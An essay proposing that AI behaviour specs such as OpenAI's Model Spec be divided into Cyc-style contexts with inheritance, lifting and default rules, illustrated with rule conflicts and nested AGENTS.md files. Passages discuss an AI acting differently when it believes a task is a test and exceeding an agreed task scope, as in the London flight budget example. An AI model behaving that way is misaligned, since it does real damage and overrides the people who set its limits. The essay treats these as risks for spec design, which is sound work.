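| Sophistication and security | Who already knows the content and who could learn it |
| Topic | The subject and how people use the knowledge |
| Granularity | Which details the context ignores |
| Modality | Who believes the content or wants it to be true |
| Argument preference | Local rules for settling disputes between arguments |
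| Justification | Whether people have proved the content, observed it or taken it on faith |
| Local terms | Names that have a meaning only inside the context |

Lenat's group began with more than a hundred candidate dimensions and repeatedly merged the two most closely related until no close pairs remained. The last dimension in the paper's summary is "anthropacity", meaning how far the context presupposes a world with people and a history like ours. Later in the paper, Lenat decides that this isn't a dimension and replaces it with local terms.

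Lenat illustrates the scheme with a context about driving cars by day in rural America in the 1920s. Five settings describe it: the period is the 1920s, the type of time is daytime, the place is America, the type of place is rural and the topic is driving. The context may need no further assumptions. Even if each of the twelve dimensions had only ten values, there would be a trillion possible positions, so the staff would name only the few they often needed. To place a new statement, they would usually copy the settings of a similar one and adjust them. Cyc could help by making a first guess at the settings. For example, a statement that mentions cars probably applies only after their invention.

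Cyc already had vocabulary for the dimensions in 1998, but Lenat still described faster entry and reasoning as expected benefits. The scheme is therefore better evidence of what had gone wrong than of how to fix it. His criteria for choosing dimensions are still useful. A good dimension separates unrelated knowledge, breaks up the largest clumps and has values that people recognize. It should also be easy to work out whether two of its regions overlap. Lenat gives no weight to elegance, symmetry or reaching a particular number of dimensions.

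### Where specs already limit their rules

The Model Spec already limits some rules by age and by product. OpenAI (2025) says it created the system level partly so that rules could vary with the product and with characteristics of the user, such as age. The principles for users under 18 are the clearest example. OpenAI also makes three commitments for every deployment of its models and three more for its own consumer products, including ChatGPT. One of the additional commitments is that people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. OpenAI encourages outside developers to follow the additional commitments but doesn't require it, because they may not make sense everywhere.

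Many rules contain their own conditions. The preservation rule covers requests to transform text, and another rule covers output that a program will read. But the writers have to repeat such a condition in each rule that needs it, and they can easily leave it out of one. If they grouped those rules into a context, they would state the condition once.

The October 2026 version adds a section on how models should use memories and earlier conversations. "Context" there means information about the user, not a set of rules, but the idea is related because two of the section's rules stop the model from carrying something out of the setting where it was appropriate. According to KIberblick, the model should not treat a request made in one setting as a lasting preference unless the user says so. If a user once mentioned her pregnancy, the model must not reveal it in a message it drafts to her colleagues.

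OpenAI rejects a boundary between real and simulated work. Under a root-level rule that Mowshowitz quotes, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even when a task looks like a simulation or a test. If a spec put simulated work in a separate context with looser rules, a model that wrongly concluded it was in a test could do real damage. Maintainers should avoid dividing contexts along dimensions where a mistake by the model would switch off an important safeguard.

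### Dividing a spec step by step

The user level is a sensible place to start, because it contains four of the five confirmed conflicts. Root rules are less suitable because OpenAI describes them as fixed for all instances of its models, and VeriSpec's audit confirmed no conflicts among them. Dividing them would add risk for little apparent benefit.

The maintainers first choose their dimensions. Five seem useful for a spec, and existing rules already depend on each of them.

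| Dimension | Possible values | A rule that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Task type | Transforming supplied material; answering a question; writing something new | Change only what the user asked to change |
| Deployment setting | A person reads the output; a program reads it | Add no comments to output for a program |
| User's age | Under 18; adult | The additional safeguards for minors |
| Fiction or fact | Creative work; claims about the world | Do not impose an objective point of view on creative work |
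| Acting or advising | The model takes actions; the model only gives advice | Prefer actions that someone can undo |

Lenat's dimensions already include age, under culture, and something close to the distinction between fiction and fact, under modality. None of them separates acting from advising, because Cyc's statements only describe the world.

The values in the table combine in 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 ways. If each combination had its own context and each rule belonged to only one, the 87 user-level rules would average fewer than two per context. Combining classifications shrinks groups quickly. VeriSpec grouped rules by both topic and authority level, and Xie and colleagues report that 101 of the 113 groups had fewer than 12 rules. Most contexts should therefore fix one or two dimensions and leave the others open. For example, a context for transforming material that a program will read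 fixes the task type and the deployment setting but covers users of any age and both fiction and fact.

Next, the maintainers write down what each context takes for granted. For the context just mentioned, the list might be:

- The user or developer supplied the material and wants it back in a changed form.
- A program will read the output, and extra text could break it.
- The user or developer, not the model, is responsible for what the material says.

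The rules can then be short, such as "Change nothing else" and "Add no comments". To find assumptions they have missed, the maintainers can look for situations where a rule would be bad advice, as Lenat did with the hurricane and the cinema. The third assumption above is the most debatable. A developer who sends in a sentence with a dangerous error, such as the wrong dose of a drug, might well want to hear about it. Once the assumption is written down, people can debate whether medical material needs different treatment.

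Placing rules in contexts was the slow part for Cyc's staff, but language models can now do much of it. VeriSpec groups rules into topics by the behavior they govern, not by shared assumptions, so its topics are not contexts, but the way Xie and colleagues checked them would also work for contexts. They wrote a yes-or-no membership test for each topic, and two language-model agents separately applied every test to a sample of 40 rules. They rewrote any test whose kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, was below 0.6. Only one test fell short, and rewriting it raised kappa from 0.48 to 0.925. Agreement between the agents shows that a test is clear, but both could still place a rule wrongly, so people should still review the rules that matter most.

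Of the 405 rules, 21 matched no topic well, and most of these describe how to resolve conflicts between instructions. Such rules belong in a general context that applies everywhere. Many other rules matched more than one topic. If rules also fit more than one context, maintainers will need a way to share them between contexts without keeping several copies.

### Checking that the assumptions belong

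Lenat's test for a well-made context is that most of its rules should rely on most of its assumptions. His example is a pair of rules for rainy weather, one about wiping your feet on the mat and one about carrying an umbrella. The first assumes that people can use their feet, and the second that they can use their arms. The rules could easily share a context, but neither assumption belongs to the context as a whole. For example, the assumption about feet isn't needed for the umbrella rule, since someone in an electric wheelchair may still need an umbrella.

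Maintainers can apply the test by imagining that an assumption is false and asking whether each rule is still just as good advice. If it is, the rule doesn't rely on that assumption. Suppose they create a context for agents, models that carry out tasks on a user's accounts. OpenAI advises such models to minimize irreversible actions, keep their actions in proportion to the goal and avoid unpleasant surprises. KIberblick describes an example from the October version in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks the user first if the bank details have changed. The maintainers might list three assumptions for this context: the agent's actions have lasting effects, the user isn't watching every step, and money is at stake.

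The assumption about money fails the test because only the rule about bank details relies on it. The advice on irreversible actions, proportion and surprises holds without it, since an agent can also do great harm by deleting files. Lenat suggests that the maintainers either move the payment rules into a smaller context or write the condition into each rule that needs it. The second repair is simpler for a single payment rule, but a separate context would save repetition if there were ten.

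An assumption that doesn't belong in a context narrows every rule there. If the assumption about money stayed, the rule against irreversible actions would no longer cover deleting files, and people might not notice until an agent deleted something important. Placing a rule in too wide a context is usually a safer mistake, because it tends to produce conflicts, and an audit can find some of those. Maintainers who are unsure where a protective rule belongs should therefore choose the wider context.

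### How many pairs remain

A division can also reduce the number of pairs of rules that maintainers need to check for conflicts. A spec with 90 rules, about as many as the Model Spec has at user level, has 90 × 89 / 2 = 4,005 pairs. If the maintainers divide the rules into six separate contexts of 15, each context has 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 pairs, so the total falls to 630, a reduction of 84%.

This best case requires every rule to belong to exactly one context. Suppose instead that 30 of the rules apply everywhere and the other 60 fall into six contexts of ten. Now the maintainers can skip only the pairs that combine rules from two different specialized contexts. There are 15 ways to choose two of the six contexts, and each gives 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of rules. The maintainers can therefore skip 1,500 pairs but must still check 2,505, a reduction of only 37%.

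It also requires that no two contexts apply at once. A 16-year-old who asks for a ghost story is in the contexts for both minors and fiction, so rules from the two can conflict. Contexts that fix different dimensions can overlap. Maintainers can safely skip a pair only if the two contexts have values on the same dimension that exclude each other, such as under 18 and adult. Two values on the same dimension can also apply together, as when a user asks a model in a single message to comment an old function and write a new one.

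### Which of the five conflicts scoping removes

The five confirmed conflicts show what maintainers can achieve by scoping, which means limiting a rule to certain contexts. Maintainers could make any conflict disappear on paper by narrowing one of the two rules until it no longer applies. Sometimes this corrects a rule that was broader than its writers intended, but sometimes it favors the other rule without acknowledging that choice. To tell which, maintainers can ask whether the reason for the rule they want to narrow still applies in the disputed situation.

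| Conflict | Rule to narrow | Does its reason still apply? | Can scoping remove the conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monologue defending slavery | State clearly that human-rights violations are wrong | No | Yes |
| Translating the sentence about Canberra | Point out false premises | Mostly not | Yes |
| Reassuring the worried parent | Be polite about worries over self-image | No | Yes, in this case |
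| Commenting the faulty script | Code for use should run | Yes | No |
| Leaving something out for legal reasons | Tell the user about the omission | Yes | No |

The monologue is the easiest case. The human-rights rule is probably meant to stop a model from treating slavery as an open issue when someone sincerely asks about it. A character's speech in a play doesn't answer such a question. If the maintainers place the rule in a context for claims about the world, it will no longer interfere with fiction. They would need to define fiction carefully, though, because a user who wants propaganda can call it a monologue.

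The developer's translation request doesn't depend on Canberra being the capital of New Zealand, because the false sentence is only material to translate. The rule on false premises makes most sense for requests such as "Which part of New Zealand is Canberra in?", where a direct answer would reinforce the user's mistake. The maintainers can limit the rule to such requests. Someone who thinks a translator should always report errors would disagree, and would have to treat this as a real conflict between accuracy and a usable output.

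The permission to be polite mentions self-image and body dysmorphia, a disorder in which people are preoccupied with flaws they see in their appearance, so it was evidently meant for questions about looks. The maintainers can limit it to worries about appearance, and then only the rule against flattery applies to a parent who has put a child at risk. But this resolves only the case in VeriSpec's report. If a user with body dysmorphia asks whether their nose is ugly, both rules still apply, and the maintainers must decide whether the permission is an exception to the rule against flattery.

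Scoping doesn't help with the script. The maintainers could limit the runnable-code rule to code that the model writes itself, so that only the preservation rule would apply to a pasted script. But people who paste in a script often intend to run it, so they have the same reason to want working code as anyone else. The change would look like a clarification of the rule's scope, but it would decide the conflict against these users. A separate context for debugging exercises would help the teacher, who has no use for a repaired script. It wouldn't help a user who wants to run the script and has asked for comments only, because both rules belong in that user's context however finely the maintainers divide the spec.

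The legal conflict is similar. Both rules cover what a model should do when the law restricts its answer. The maintainers could create a narrower context for laws that also forbid any mention of the omission, but the reason for telling users is at least as strong there, since they have no other sign that something is missing. The maintainers would still have to choose whether the model should obey the law, be open with the user, or decline the whole request, if the law allows it to decline without explanation.

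## Sharing rules between contexts

Scoping keeps rules apart, but a spec's contexts also need to share many rules. Honesty, for example, matters in a translation, a payment and an answer about history. If the maintainers copied the honesty rule into every context, they would have to update every copy whenever they revised it. Cyc's staff mostly avoid such copying. According to Cycorp's *Microtheory*, each statement is in exactly one microtheory, although the same sentence can also appear in another. Other contexts inherit the statement unchanged or get it by lifting, which adapts it first.

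### How microtheories inherit

A relation called genlMt lets a specialized microtheory inherit statements from a more general one. Lenat gives the example of professional baseball games, baseball games and sporting events. A program reasoning about a professional baseball game can use the statements in all three contexts, but not those in a context for tennis, which professional baseball doesn't inherit from.

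Statements can pass down this chain unchanged because each context makes all the assumptions of the more general ones and adds its own. Suppose the context for sporting events assumes A, and the baseball context assumes A and B. A rule that depends only on A is correct in both, but a baseball rule may not work for all sporting events because it may depend on B. In *Notes on contexts (for CYC)* (1990), McCarthy applies the same idea to conclusions. A program that derives a conclusion in a general context can normally reuse it in any more specific version of that context.

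"General" here means that a context assumes less, not that it covers more. Doug Foxvog, a former ontological architect at Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, gives an example in *Doug Lenat, the Cyc Project, and Permion Inc*, a forum thread started by Sowa (2026). The microtheory for Newton's laws of motion inherits from smaller ones for the individual laws, so the smaller ones count as more general. Foxvog also says that Cyc users create a context for their project and choose what it inherits, such as flat or curved space, or one economic theory over another. Similarly, a company building a children's reading app could choose a spec's contexts for minors and for fiction.

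Lenat came to think that genlMt was too vague. It linked the United States in the 1920s to the United States in the twentieth century, human activities to animal activities, and Newtonian physics to naive physics. Most statements about the century should hold for the 1920s, which are part of it, but Newtonian physics is more accurate than naive physics and will contradict some of what it inherits. A spec's maintainers should record why one context inherits from another, so they can tell how many exceptions to expect.

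### Overriding what a context inherits

Lenat describes inheritance as a default, so a specialized context can contain a statement that contradicts and overrides an inherited one. *Microtheories*, by Robert Kahlert of Cycorp and Jennifer Sullivan, describes a version of Cyc in which a context receives everything in the contexts it inherits from, and the staff cannot block individual facts. The two accounts are compatible if a context can contradict an inherited statement but can't exclude it.

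This matters when a context needs neither a rule nor its opposite. Suppose a spec has a general rule that the model should tell people with symptoms to see a doctor. The rule is of little use to hospital staff, but a rule never to suggest a doctor would be worse, since a nurse sometimes needs to call one. Kahlert and Sullivan solve this problem by splitting the general context. In their example, if one of three Norse poems about the hero Sigurd doesn't mention a character called Guthorm, the facts about Guthorm should go into a separate microtheory from which only the other two poems inherit. In the same way, the spec's maintainers could move the rule about doctors into a context for the general public.

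### Why the most general context should hold little

Every context in Cyc inherits from BaseKB, the most general one. Lenat wanted BaseKB to hold very little, because everything in it must be true in every context without rewording. But the staff tended to put statements there to save effort. People then had to search through a huge number of statements, and the inference engine became less efficient. Foxvog says the staff later moved many statements about what kind of thing something is up to BaseKB, and considers this a major mistake. For example, the statement that Bilbo Baggins is a hobbit belongs in a context for Tolkien's stories, because it is not true in every possible world.

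In a spec, a large core (the context from which all others inherit) also makes conflicts harder to find, because its rules can conflict with rules in any context. In the earlier example of 90 rules and six specialized contexts, a core of 30 rules cut the share of rule pairs that maintainers could skip from 84% to 37%. With a core of 60, they could skip only 9%.

Maintainers can test whether a rule belongs in the core by trying it in their most unusual contexts. The rule that quoted web pages have no authority passes, since it holds for code, fiction and payments. The default of objectivity fails because a character in a play needn't be objective.

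### Lifting a rule into another context

A rule needs new wording when it moves to a context that doesn't share all the assumptions of its original one. In the simplest case, the staff add the missing assumption as a condition. Lenat's example is the Heaven's Gate cult's belief that a UFO was hiding behind the comet Hale-Bopp. The statement needs no qualification in a context that assumes the cult is right, but in a context for the editorial position of the *New York Times* it becomes "If the cult's beliefs are right, a UFO is hiding behind the comet."

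Lenat also describes a harder case, in which a context about infantry combat assumes that everyone it mentions is a male infantry soldier and contains the rule "almost everyone over 30 has a wife". The rule's correct wording in another context depends on which of these assumptions that context shares.

| New context | Wording after lifting |
|---|---|
| Military, but includes women | Almost every man over 30 has a wife |
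| Not military, but assumes everyone is male | Almost every infantry soldier over 30 has a wife |
| Neither | Almost every male infantry soldier over 30 has a wife |

If a program doesn't know where in the sentence to insert "male", it can add the full assumption as the condition "if x is a person, x is male". This condition is true for men and false for women, so the rule still applies to men but not to women. The result is clumsy but means the same as "every man".

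The rule "Add no comments", from the context for transforming material that a program will read, needs similar treatment. In a context for all transformations, it becomes "If a program will read the output, add no comments." In the core, it becomes "If someone supplies material to transform and a program will read the output, add no comments." A maintainer who copied the original wording into the core would forbid comments everywhere.

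Exceptions need lifting too, and they have their own assumptions. The umbrella rule has an exception for people who can't use their arms. Lenat imagines lifting both into Disney's *Sorcerer's Apprentice*, where an enchanted umbrella could carry itself. The exception assumes there is no magic, so it doesn't apply there, and the umbrella rule may hold even for someone who can't use their arms.

### The logic of context

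McCarthy, in *Notes on Formalizing Context*, treats contexts as objects that a program can reason about. The notation ist(c, p), for "p is true in context c", is itself a statement in some outer context. This lets the program compare contexts and state rules for moving between them. In slightly simplified notation, the rule for inheritance is:

specializes(s, g) and ist(g, p) and not ab(p, s, g) → ist(s, p)

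If context s is a specialized version of context g, then any statement p that is true in g is also true in s, unless p is abnormal ("ab") for that pair of contexts. The specialized context therefore inherits statements by default, and someone can create an exception by stating that a particular p is abnormal.

McCarthy illustrates lifting with toy blocks. In a simple theory that leaves out time, x is above y if x is on y. A robot that moves blocks needs to record when each fact holds, so in its context "on" and "above" take a third argument, the situation. That context includes the fact that block A is on block B in situation S0, and the robot needs to work out whether A is above B in S0.

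1. A lifting rule translates on(A, B, S0) into on(A, B), which is true in a temporary context for S0.
2. A second lifting rule makes everything in the simple theory available in that temporary context.
3. The program enters the temporary context and derives above(A, B).
4. It leaves the context, and a third lifting rule translates the result back into above(A, B, S0).

Whoever wrote the simple theory did not have to consider time. Someone else had to write the lifting rules, but one set covers every statement about "on" and "above". A spec's writers could likewise write short rules for fiction without mentioning age or deployment setting, as long as someone decides how those rules should combine with those from other contexts.

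R. V. Guha, who did most of the work of adding contexts to Cyc, kept the number of lifting rules down with another default: terms keep their meaning between contexts unless someone states otherwise. But their meaning sometimes changes. *A treatment of emotions from the perspective of contexts/microtheories* (1990) uses the example of Fred, who is happy at his graduation. One context records only that Fred is happy, another that he is happy about his graduation, and a third that he is happy about becoming a graduate. Lifting the statement from the first context to the second requires adding a detail that the original left out.

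McCarthy describes a similar problem with two databases of jet engine prices, one from General Electric and one from the US Air Force. The prices rest on different assumptions about spare parts and warranties, so a program that compares them needs a third context in which it can state what each price includes. The meaning of terms in a spec can also depend on context. "Keep answers brief" might mean one sentence in a voice assistant and a page in a research tool, so a maintainer who moves the rule between them should state the length.

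### Bridge rules between contexts

McCarthy's lifting rules belong to an outer context that can describe the contexts below it. *Multilanguage hierarchical logics* (Giunchiglia and Serafini, 1994) instead gives the parts of a system their own languages. In this tradition, bridge rules connect the contexts. Each rule has its condition in one context and its conclusion in another. For example, if p is true in context 1, a bridge rule can add q to context 2.

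*Equilibria in Heterogeneous Nonmonotonic Multi-Context Systems* (Brewka and Eiter, 2007) extended this to contexts that use different logics, and allowed bridge rules to depend on the absence of a conclusion in another context. A spec could include the bridge rule "If the age context does not contain the conclusion that the user is under 18, the fiction context permits graphic violence." This rule permits graphic violence when the user's age is unknown. Maintainers who wanted to prevent that would instead require the age context to contain the conclusion that the user is an adult. The two versions differ only when there is too little evidence to tell whether the user is an adult, which is probably common.

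The goal is an equilibrium, a set of conclusions for each context that fits both its own content and what the bridge rules bring in. There may not be one. Brewka, Ellmauthaler and colleagues, in *Inconsistency Management in Reactive Multi-context Systems*, study this problem in systems that process a continuous stream of input. A small example shows how it can arise even when each context is consistent:

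- The writing context adds a warning if the safety context does not conclude that the answer is safe.
- The safety context concludes that an answer is safe if the writing context has added a warning.

If the answer includes a warning, it is safe, so the writing context has no reason to add one. If the answer has no warning, it isn't safe, so the writing context must add one. Each case therefore leads to the other. A language model would probably add the warning, as the writers intended, but the example shows that checking each context separately isn't enough.

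### Exceptions that need a justification

General rules have little effect if contexts can override them freely. *Enhancing Context Knowledge Repositories with Justifiable Exceptions* (Bozzato, Eiter and Serafini, 2018) describes a system that allows an override only where it can prove that the override is needed. The system has one global context and many local ones. Local contexts can override the global context's defaults but not its fixed knowledge.

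They give the example of a program that recommends events to tourists in the Italian region of Trentino. That a certain castle is in the city of Trento is fixed. "Cheap events are interesting" is a default. One tourist isn't interested in sports events at any price, and the local context for that tourist says so. Suppose there is a cheap football match:

1. The default implies that the match is interesting.
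2. The system proposes an exception to the default for this match.
3. It looks for a justification, which consists of facts that contradict the default. The match is cheap, and since it is a sports event, the local context implies that it isn't interesting.
4. Both facts are provable, so the system accepts the exception.

The default still covers a cheap concert, because nothing shows that this tourist would find it uninteresting. An exception therefore suspends a rule for one case only.

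If two defaults conflict and the system could justify an exception to either, it keeps both possibilities as separate models and treats a conclusion as certain only if it holds in all of them. Deciding whether any acceptable model exists is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case. In tests of a prototype, the running time depended on the proportion of defaults and the number of exceptions.

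### Core rules and local exceptions in a spec

The same structure suits a spec. Hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb, would be fixed in the core, and every context would inherit them. If a context contradicted a hard rule, the maintainers would treat the contradiction as an error to repair before training, not an exception. Other rules in the core would be defaults. For each local exception, the maintainers would name the default it overrides and the facts the model must establish before using the exception.

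In the translation about Canberra, the model should point out false premises by default, except in output that another program will read. If the developer has said that the translation goes straight into a program, the exception applies and the model returns only the translation. If nothing in the message indicates where the output will go, the default applies and the model mentions the error. The exception covers only this request, so the model should still correct the developer if they later ask which part of New Zealand Canberra is in.

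The Model Spec already works partly in this way. It calls for stronger evidence to set aside a user-level default than to set aside a guideline. Its rule on side effects in apparent simulations is also structured like a default with a justified exception.

However, in the system of Bozzato and colleagues, a proof that justifies an exception shows only that the exception follows from the contents of the knowledge base, not that those contents are true or the exception wise. A model often has only the user's word for the facts, so a teenager who claims to be 30 may satisfy the written condition for an exception. This is a reason to make the most important protections hard rules, which no user's claim can remove.

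### Conclusions that get lost

The early version of Cyc's contexts fell well short of these designs. Besides the amount of work lifting took, Lenat reports a problem familiar from programming languages that divide code into packages. If one context contained "P implies Q" and another contained P, Cyc could conclude Q in a third context only if both statements were available there.

A divided spec could have the same fault. Suppose a company offers a writing assistant to schools:

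- The context for minors says that if a user is under 18, the model should leave out graphic violence.
- The context for this product says that its users are pupils aged 12 to 15.
- A pupil asks for a war story, and the model consults only the context for fiction.

The first two statements together require a less graphic story, but the model doesn't combine them. An audit for conflicts won't find the fault, because no two rules conflict. Maintainers would have to check which rules should apply to this request and whether the model has access to all of them.

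Foxvog's description of how people use Cyc suggests fixing this by building a context for the task that inherits from every relevant context. Here, those would be the contexts for fiction, minors and the product. The model could then reach the missing conclusion. But combining contexts also brings back the conflicts that the maintainers separated them to avoid.

### A request in two contexts at once

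Suppose the pupil is 15 and wants a story about the First World War for an English assignment, with a battle "described in full, gory detail". The spec's fiction context includes the rule "Give a scene the level of detail the user asks for," and its context for minors includes "Leave out graphic violence." Each rule makes sense and each context is consistent on its own, but a context for this request inherits both rules, and no story can satisfy both.

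Kahlert and Sullivan describe the same problem in Cyc. Sigurd dies in the forest in one poem and in bed in another. Each poem can have a consistent microtheory, but a microtheory that inherits from both will be inconsistent.

Cyc can avoid merging the contexts by querying each one separately with the ist operator. It can ask where Sigurd died according to one poem, then according to the other, and report both answers. A language model could do the same with the war story. It would find that both contexts call for writing the story, setting it in the war and including the battle, and that they differ only on how graphic the battle should be. The approach of Bozzato and colleagues gives a similar result, with two possible logical models that differ only in whether the scene is graphic.

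This narrows the disagreement but doesn't settle it. A scholar can report two accounts of Sigurd's death, but the pupil needs one story. The maintainers could make the rule for minors a hard rule, or rank one context above the other. They could also write a rule specifically for fiction requested by minors, such as "Convey the horror of violence through its effects on the characters, without graphic descriptions of injuries." Writing a new rule takes work, but it would probably serve a pupil studying the war better than dropping one of the existing rules.

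The number of such overlaps grows quickly. The five dimensions suggested earlier for a spec have eleven values in total, so giving each value its own context would create 55 pairs of contexts. Seven of these pairs combine two values of the same dimension, such as under 18 and adult. In each of the other 48, both contexts can apply to the same request. Most of these 48 pairs will need no special rule, but the maintainers should try at least one difficult request for each.

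### Nested instruction files for coding agents

Coding agents already use a simple form of inheritance. A software project can have instruction files for agents, often named AGENTS.md, in several folders. The file in the top folder applies to the whole project, and a file in a subfolder applies only to that subfolder. When two files conflict, the agent usually follows the one nearest to the code it is editing.

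Suppose the top file has three instructions: indent code by four spaces, run the tests before finishing, and never store passwords in the code. The file in the "website" folder sets the indent to two spaces. An agent editing the website should use two spaces but still run the tests and keep passwords out of the code. This is inheritance with a local exception, so the writer of the website file doesn't have to repeat the other two instructions. An agent that read only the nearest file would miss those two, much as Cyc missed conclusions when a statement wasn't available in the context where it was needed.

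Giving the nearest file precedence works well for indentation but badly for passwords. If someone wrote "Passwords for test accounts may go in the code" in the website file, that instruction would take precedence too. The convention has no equivalent of a hard rule and doesn't require anyone to justify an override. A team that wants to be sure no passwords end up in the code needs a safeguard outside the instruction files, such as a program that rejects any change containing a password.

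Folders also avoid some overlaps. Each has only one parent, so a file in "website" never inherits instructions from both "website" and "server". But a task can still involve both folders. Suppose an agent renames a function that both use. It can indent each file according to the nearest instructions, but it has to describe the whole change in a single message. The website instructions specify French for messages, while the server instructions specify English. Neither set is nearer to a message about both folders, so the agent has to choose a language or ask.

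## Writing rules as defaults with exceptions

A local exception works only if the general rule can be overridden in one case and still hold in the others. Ordinary universal statements don't allow this. If a knowledge base contains both "all birds fly" and "penguins are birds that don't fly", adding a single penguin produces a contradiction. Cyc's builders needed a form of rule that allows exceptions, and spec writers can use it too.

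### Birds, penguins and abnormality

The usual solution is to add a condition that the case is normal. In slightly simplified notation, Cyc's version of "birds usually fly" is:

bird(x) and not ab₁(x) → flies(x)

If x is a bird and isn't abnormal in the way that matters for this rule, then x flies. The 1 in ab₁ limits the abnormality to this rule. A penguin is abnormal as a flier but lays eggs like any other bird, so a rule about eggs would use ab₂ and still cover penguins.

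Suppose Tweety is a canary. Nothing in the knowledge base suggests that Tweety is abnormal, so Cyc assumes that Tweety is normal and concludes that it flies. This reasoning is an argument in Cyc's sense because it depends on that assumption.

Opus is a penguin, and the knowledge base also contains the statement:

penguin(x) → bird(x) and not flies(x)

1. Opus is a penguin, so Opus is a bird and doesn't fly.
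2. If Opus were normal in the sense of ab₁, the rule about birds would imply that Opus flies, which contradicts step 1.
3. So Opus is abnormal in that sense, and the rule about birds doesn't apply.

Nobody had to edit the rule about birds or mention penguins in it. The rule also remains true, since it never covered abnormal birds.

The staff can also state an abnormality directly. "If x is an injured bird, then ab₁(x)" blocks the conclusion that an injured canary flies, but doesn't imply that it can't fly. A spec needs this kind of exception when neither a rule nor its opposite fits. For example, it shouldn't require the model to advise hospital staff to see a doctor, but it shouldn't forbid that advice either.

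### Reiter's defaults and McCarthy's circumscription

A logic of defaults has to define when a program may assume that a case is normal. Raymond Reiter and John McCarthy each published an answer in 1980. Reiter added a new kind of inference rule, written a : b / c. If a holds, and b is consistent with everything the program has established, the program may conclude c. For birds, the rule is:

bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x)

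The program adds "Tweety flies" because Tweety is a bird and the statement contradicts nothing else. It doesn't add "Opus flies", which contradicts the statement about penguins. This consistency check, which Crawford and Etherington tried to speed up, replaces the abnormality condition.

McCarthy's method, circumscription, keeps the abnormality condition and assumes that as few things as possible are abnormal. Take a world that contains only Tweety and Opus. The facts imply that Opus is abnormal and leave Tweety open, so the set of abnormal things is either Opus alone or both birds. The smaller set is Opus alone. Tweety is therefore normal, and flies. In symbols, with T(ab, flies) standing for everything in the knowledge base:

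T(ab, flies), and there are no p and q such that T(p, q) and p < ab

Here p is an alternative set of abnormal things, and q is an alternative set of flying things. p < ab means that ab contains everything in p and at least one other thing. The set p can be empty. The formula therefore excludes any set of abnormal things that could be smaller without contradicting the facts.

The two methods agree about Tweety and Opus but can differ in other cases. Suppose canaries and swallows each have their own default that they fly, and the program has established only that Polly is one or the other. In Reiter's logic, the program can't apply either default because it can't establish which kind of bird Polly is. Under circumscription, the program assumes that Polly is a normal canary or a normal swallow, and concludes that Polly flies because both do. Readers of a spec should reason in the second way.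 If a model can't tell whether a user is a teacher or a pupil, it should explain the method if the rules for both call for it.

In classical logic, which logicians call monotonic, a new premise can add conclusions but never remove one. Reasoning with defaults is non-monotonic. Once the program is told that Tweety has a broken wing, it must withdraw the conclusion that Tweety flies. This makes defaults harder to maintain, because a conclusion can depend on the absence of a statement. After adding a rule, maintainers may need to work out again what a model should do in a situation covered elsewhere in the spec.

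### Cyc's experience as of 1990

By 1990, only about 5 percent of Cyc's knowledge held without exception, as "Every penguin is a bird" does. Cyc therefore used five truth values: certainly true, true by default, unknown, false by default and certainly false. If an argument used even one default, its conclusion was true only by default. A statement known with certainty could then replace that conclusion without causing a contradiction.

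By contrast, 205 of the 405 rules that VeriSpec counts in the Model Spec are at root or system level, so developers and users cannot override them. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a company can decide that its models will never help make a bomb, whereas nobody can make all birds fly by deciding that they do. A rule at either level may still include exceptions in its own wording.

Cyc's builders kept the logic of defaults simple. Guha (1990) explains in *The Representation of Defaults in Cyc* that the best ways of choosing between competing defaults were likely to change, so the builders put them into the knowledge base as explicit statements, which they could revise without changing the logic. Spec writers could likewise use one fixed form for all rules and record the priorities between them separately.

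### Why numerical weights are a poor substitute

Early on, Cyc's staff could give a statement a numerical certainty score. They abandoned the scores because different people's scores could not be compared. One person's 90 might express the same confidence as another's 80, but a program would treat the first statement as more certain.

A spec could give each principle a weight, such as 90 for honesty and 85 for privacy. With 405 weights, it could settle nearly all of the 81,810 possible pairs of rules. But the writers would not have thought about most of those pairs, and a five-point gap between two people's guesses could decide whether a model reveals a secret. Weights are also harder to check than certainty scores, because people can check a score for "birds fly" by counting birds, but they have nothing to count that would show how much honesty matters.

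Adding weights together can give absurd results. If brevity, friendliness and a consistent tone each have a weight of 35, their total of 105 outweighs honesty at 90. Single weights also can't capture a case where privacy should come before openness in a message to a user's colleagues but not in a private chat with the user.

A small team could make its numbers more comparable by adjusting them until the results on shared examples looked right. But the numbers would then come from the team's judgments about those examples, which it could write down directly. Ranking values takes less information than weighting them, because nobody has to say how much more one value matters than another. Xie and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which detailed rankings of values improved models' alignment.

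### Four Model Spec rules as defaults

Maintainers can use this form in a spec by writing each rule in four parts: when it applies, what it requires, its exceptions, and what may override it. An exception is part of the rule and limits where it applies, while an override comes from outside the rule, for example from a user's instruction or a higher-ranked rule. VeriSpec's format has no separate item for exceptions, which stay in the attached passages. The table uses the October 2025 text.

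| Rule and level | Condition | Requirement | Exceptions | What may override it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of autonomy (root) | The model is working on a task with an agreed scope | Stay within the scope | None | Nothing, but the user or developer can approve a new scope |
| Apparent simulations (root) | The model's actions have side effects | Treat the side effects as real | Someone has explicitly instructed the model otherwise | Nothing |
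| Good intentions (root) | An instruction is ambiguous | Assume the user means well | None stated | Instructions from "higher levels" |
| Runnable code (user) | The model generates code for functional use | The code has no syntax errors | "Typically" implies some, but the text lists none | Higher levels, or an explicit instruction from a developer or user |

OpenAI writes that "No exceptions apply" to the rule on scope, even if an action outside the scope seems to be in the user's interest. In one of its examples, a model books a business trip to London with a budget of $4,000. If the last suitable flight would bring the total to $4,010, the model must ask first, even if the user is asleep and the fare is about to expire. OpenAI evidently would rather risk losing the flight than let the model decide for itself when a limit matters.

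The same section is less clear about high-risk activities such as hacking and deception. It prohibits them "always", then adds "unless explicitly authorized by applicable instructions". This is a default with an exception, but a reader who stops at "always" will take it for an absolute ban.

The rule on apparent simulations doesn't specify whose instruction counts. Developers and users cannot override a root rule, but here an instruction can satisfy an exception that the rule already contains. A developer testing an agent may presumably give that instruction, and a web page may not, because quoted text has no authority. It is less certain whether a user may give it, and the October 2026 wording that Mowshowitz quotes doesn't specify this either.

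Since that revision, the broader rule on limiting side effects has been at user level, so an explicit instruction can override it. The effect may be small, even though the change looks major. Mowshowitz reports Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do.

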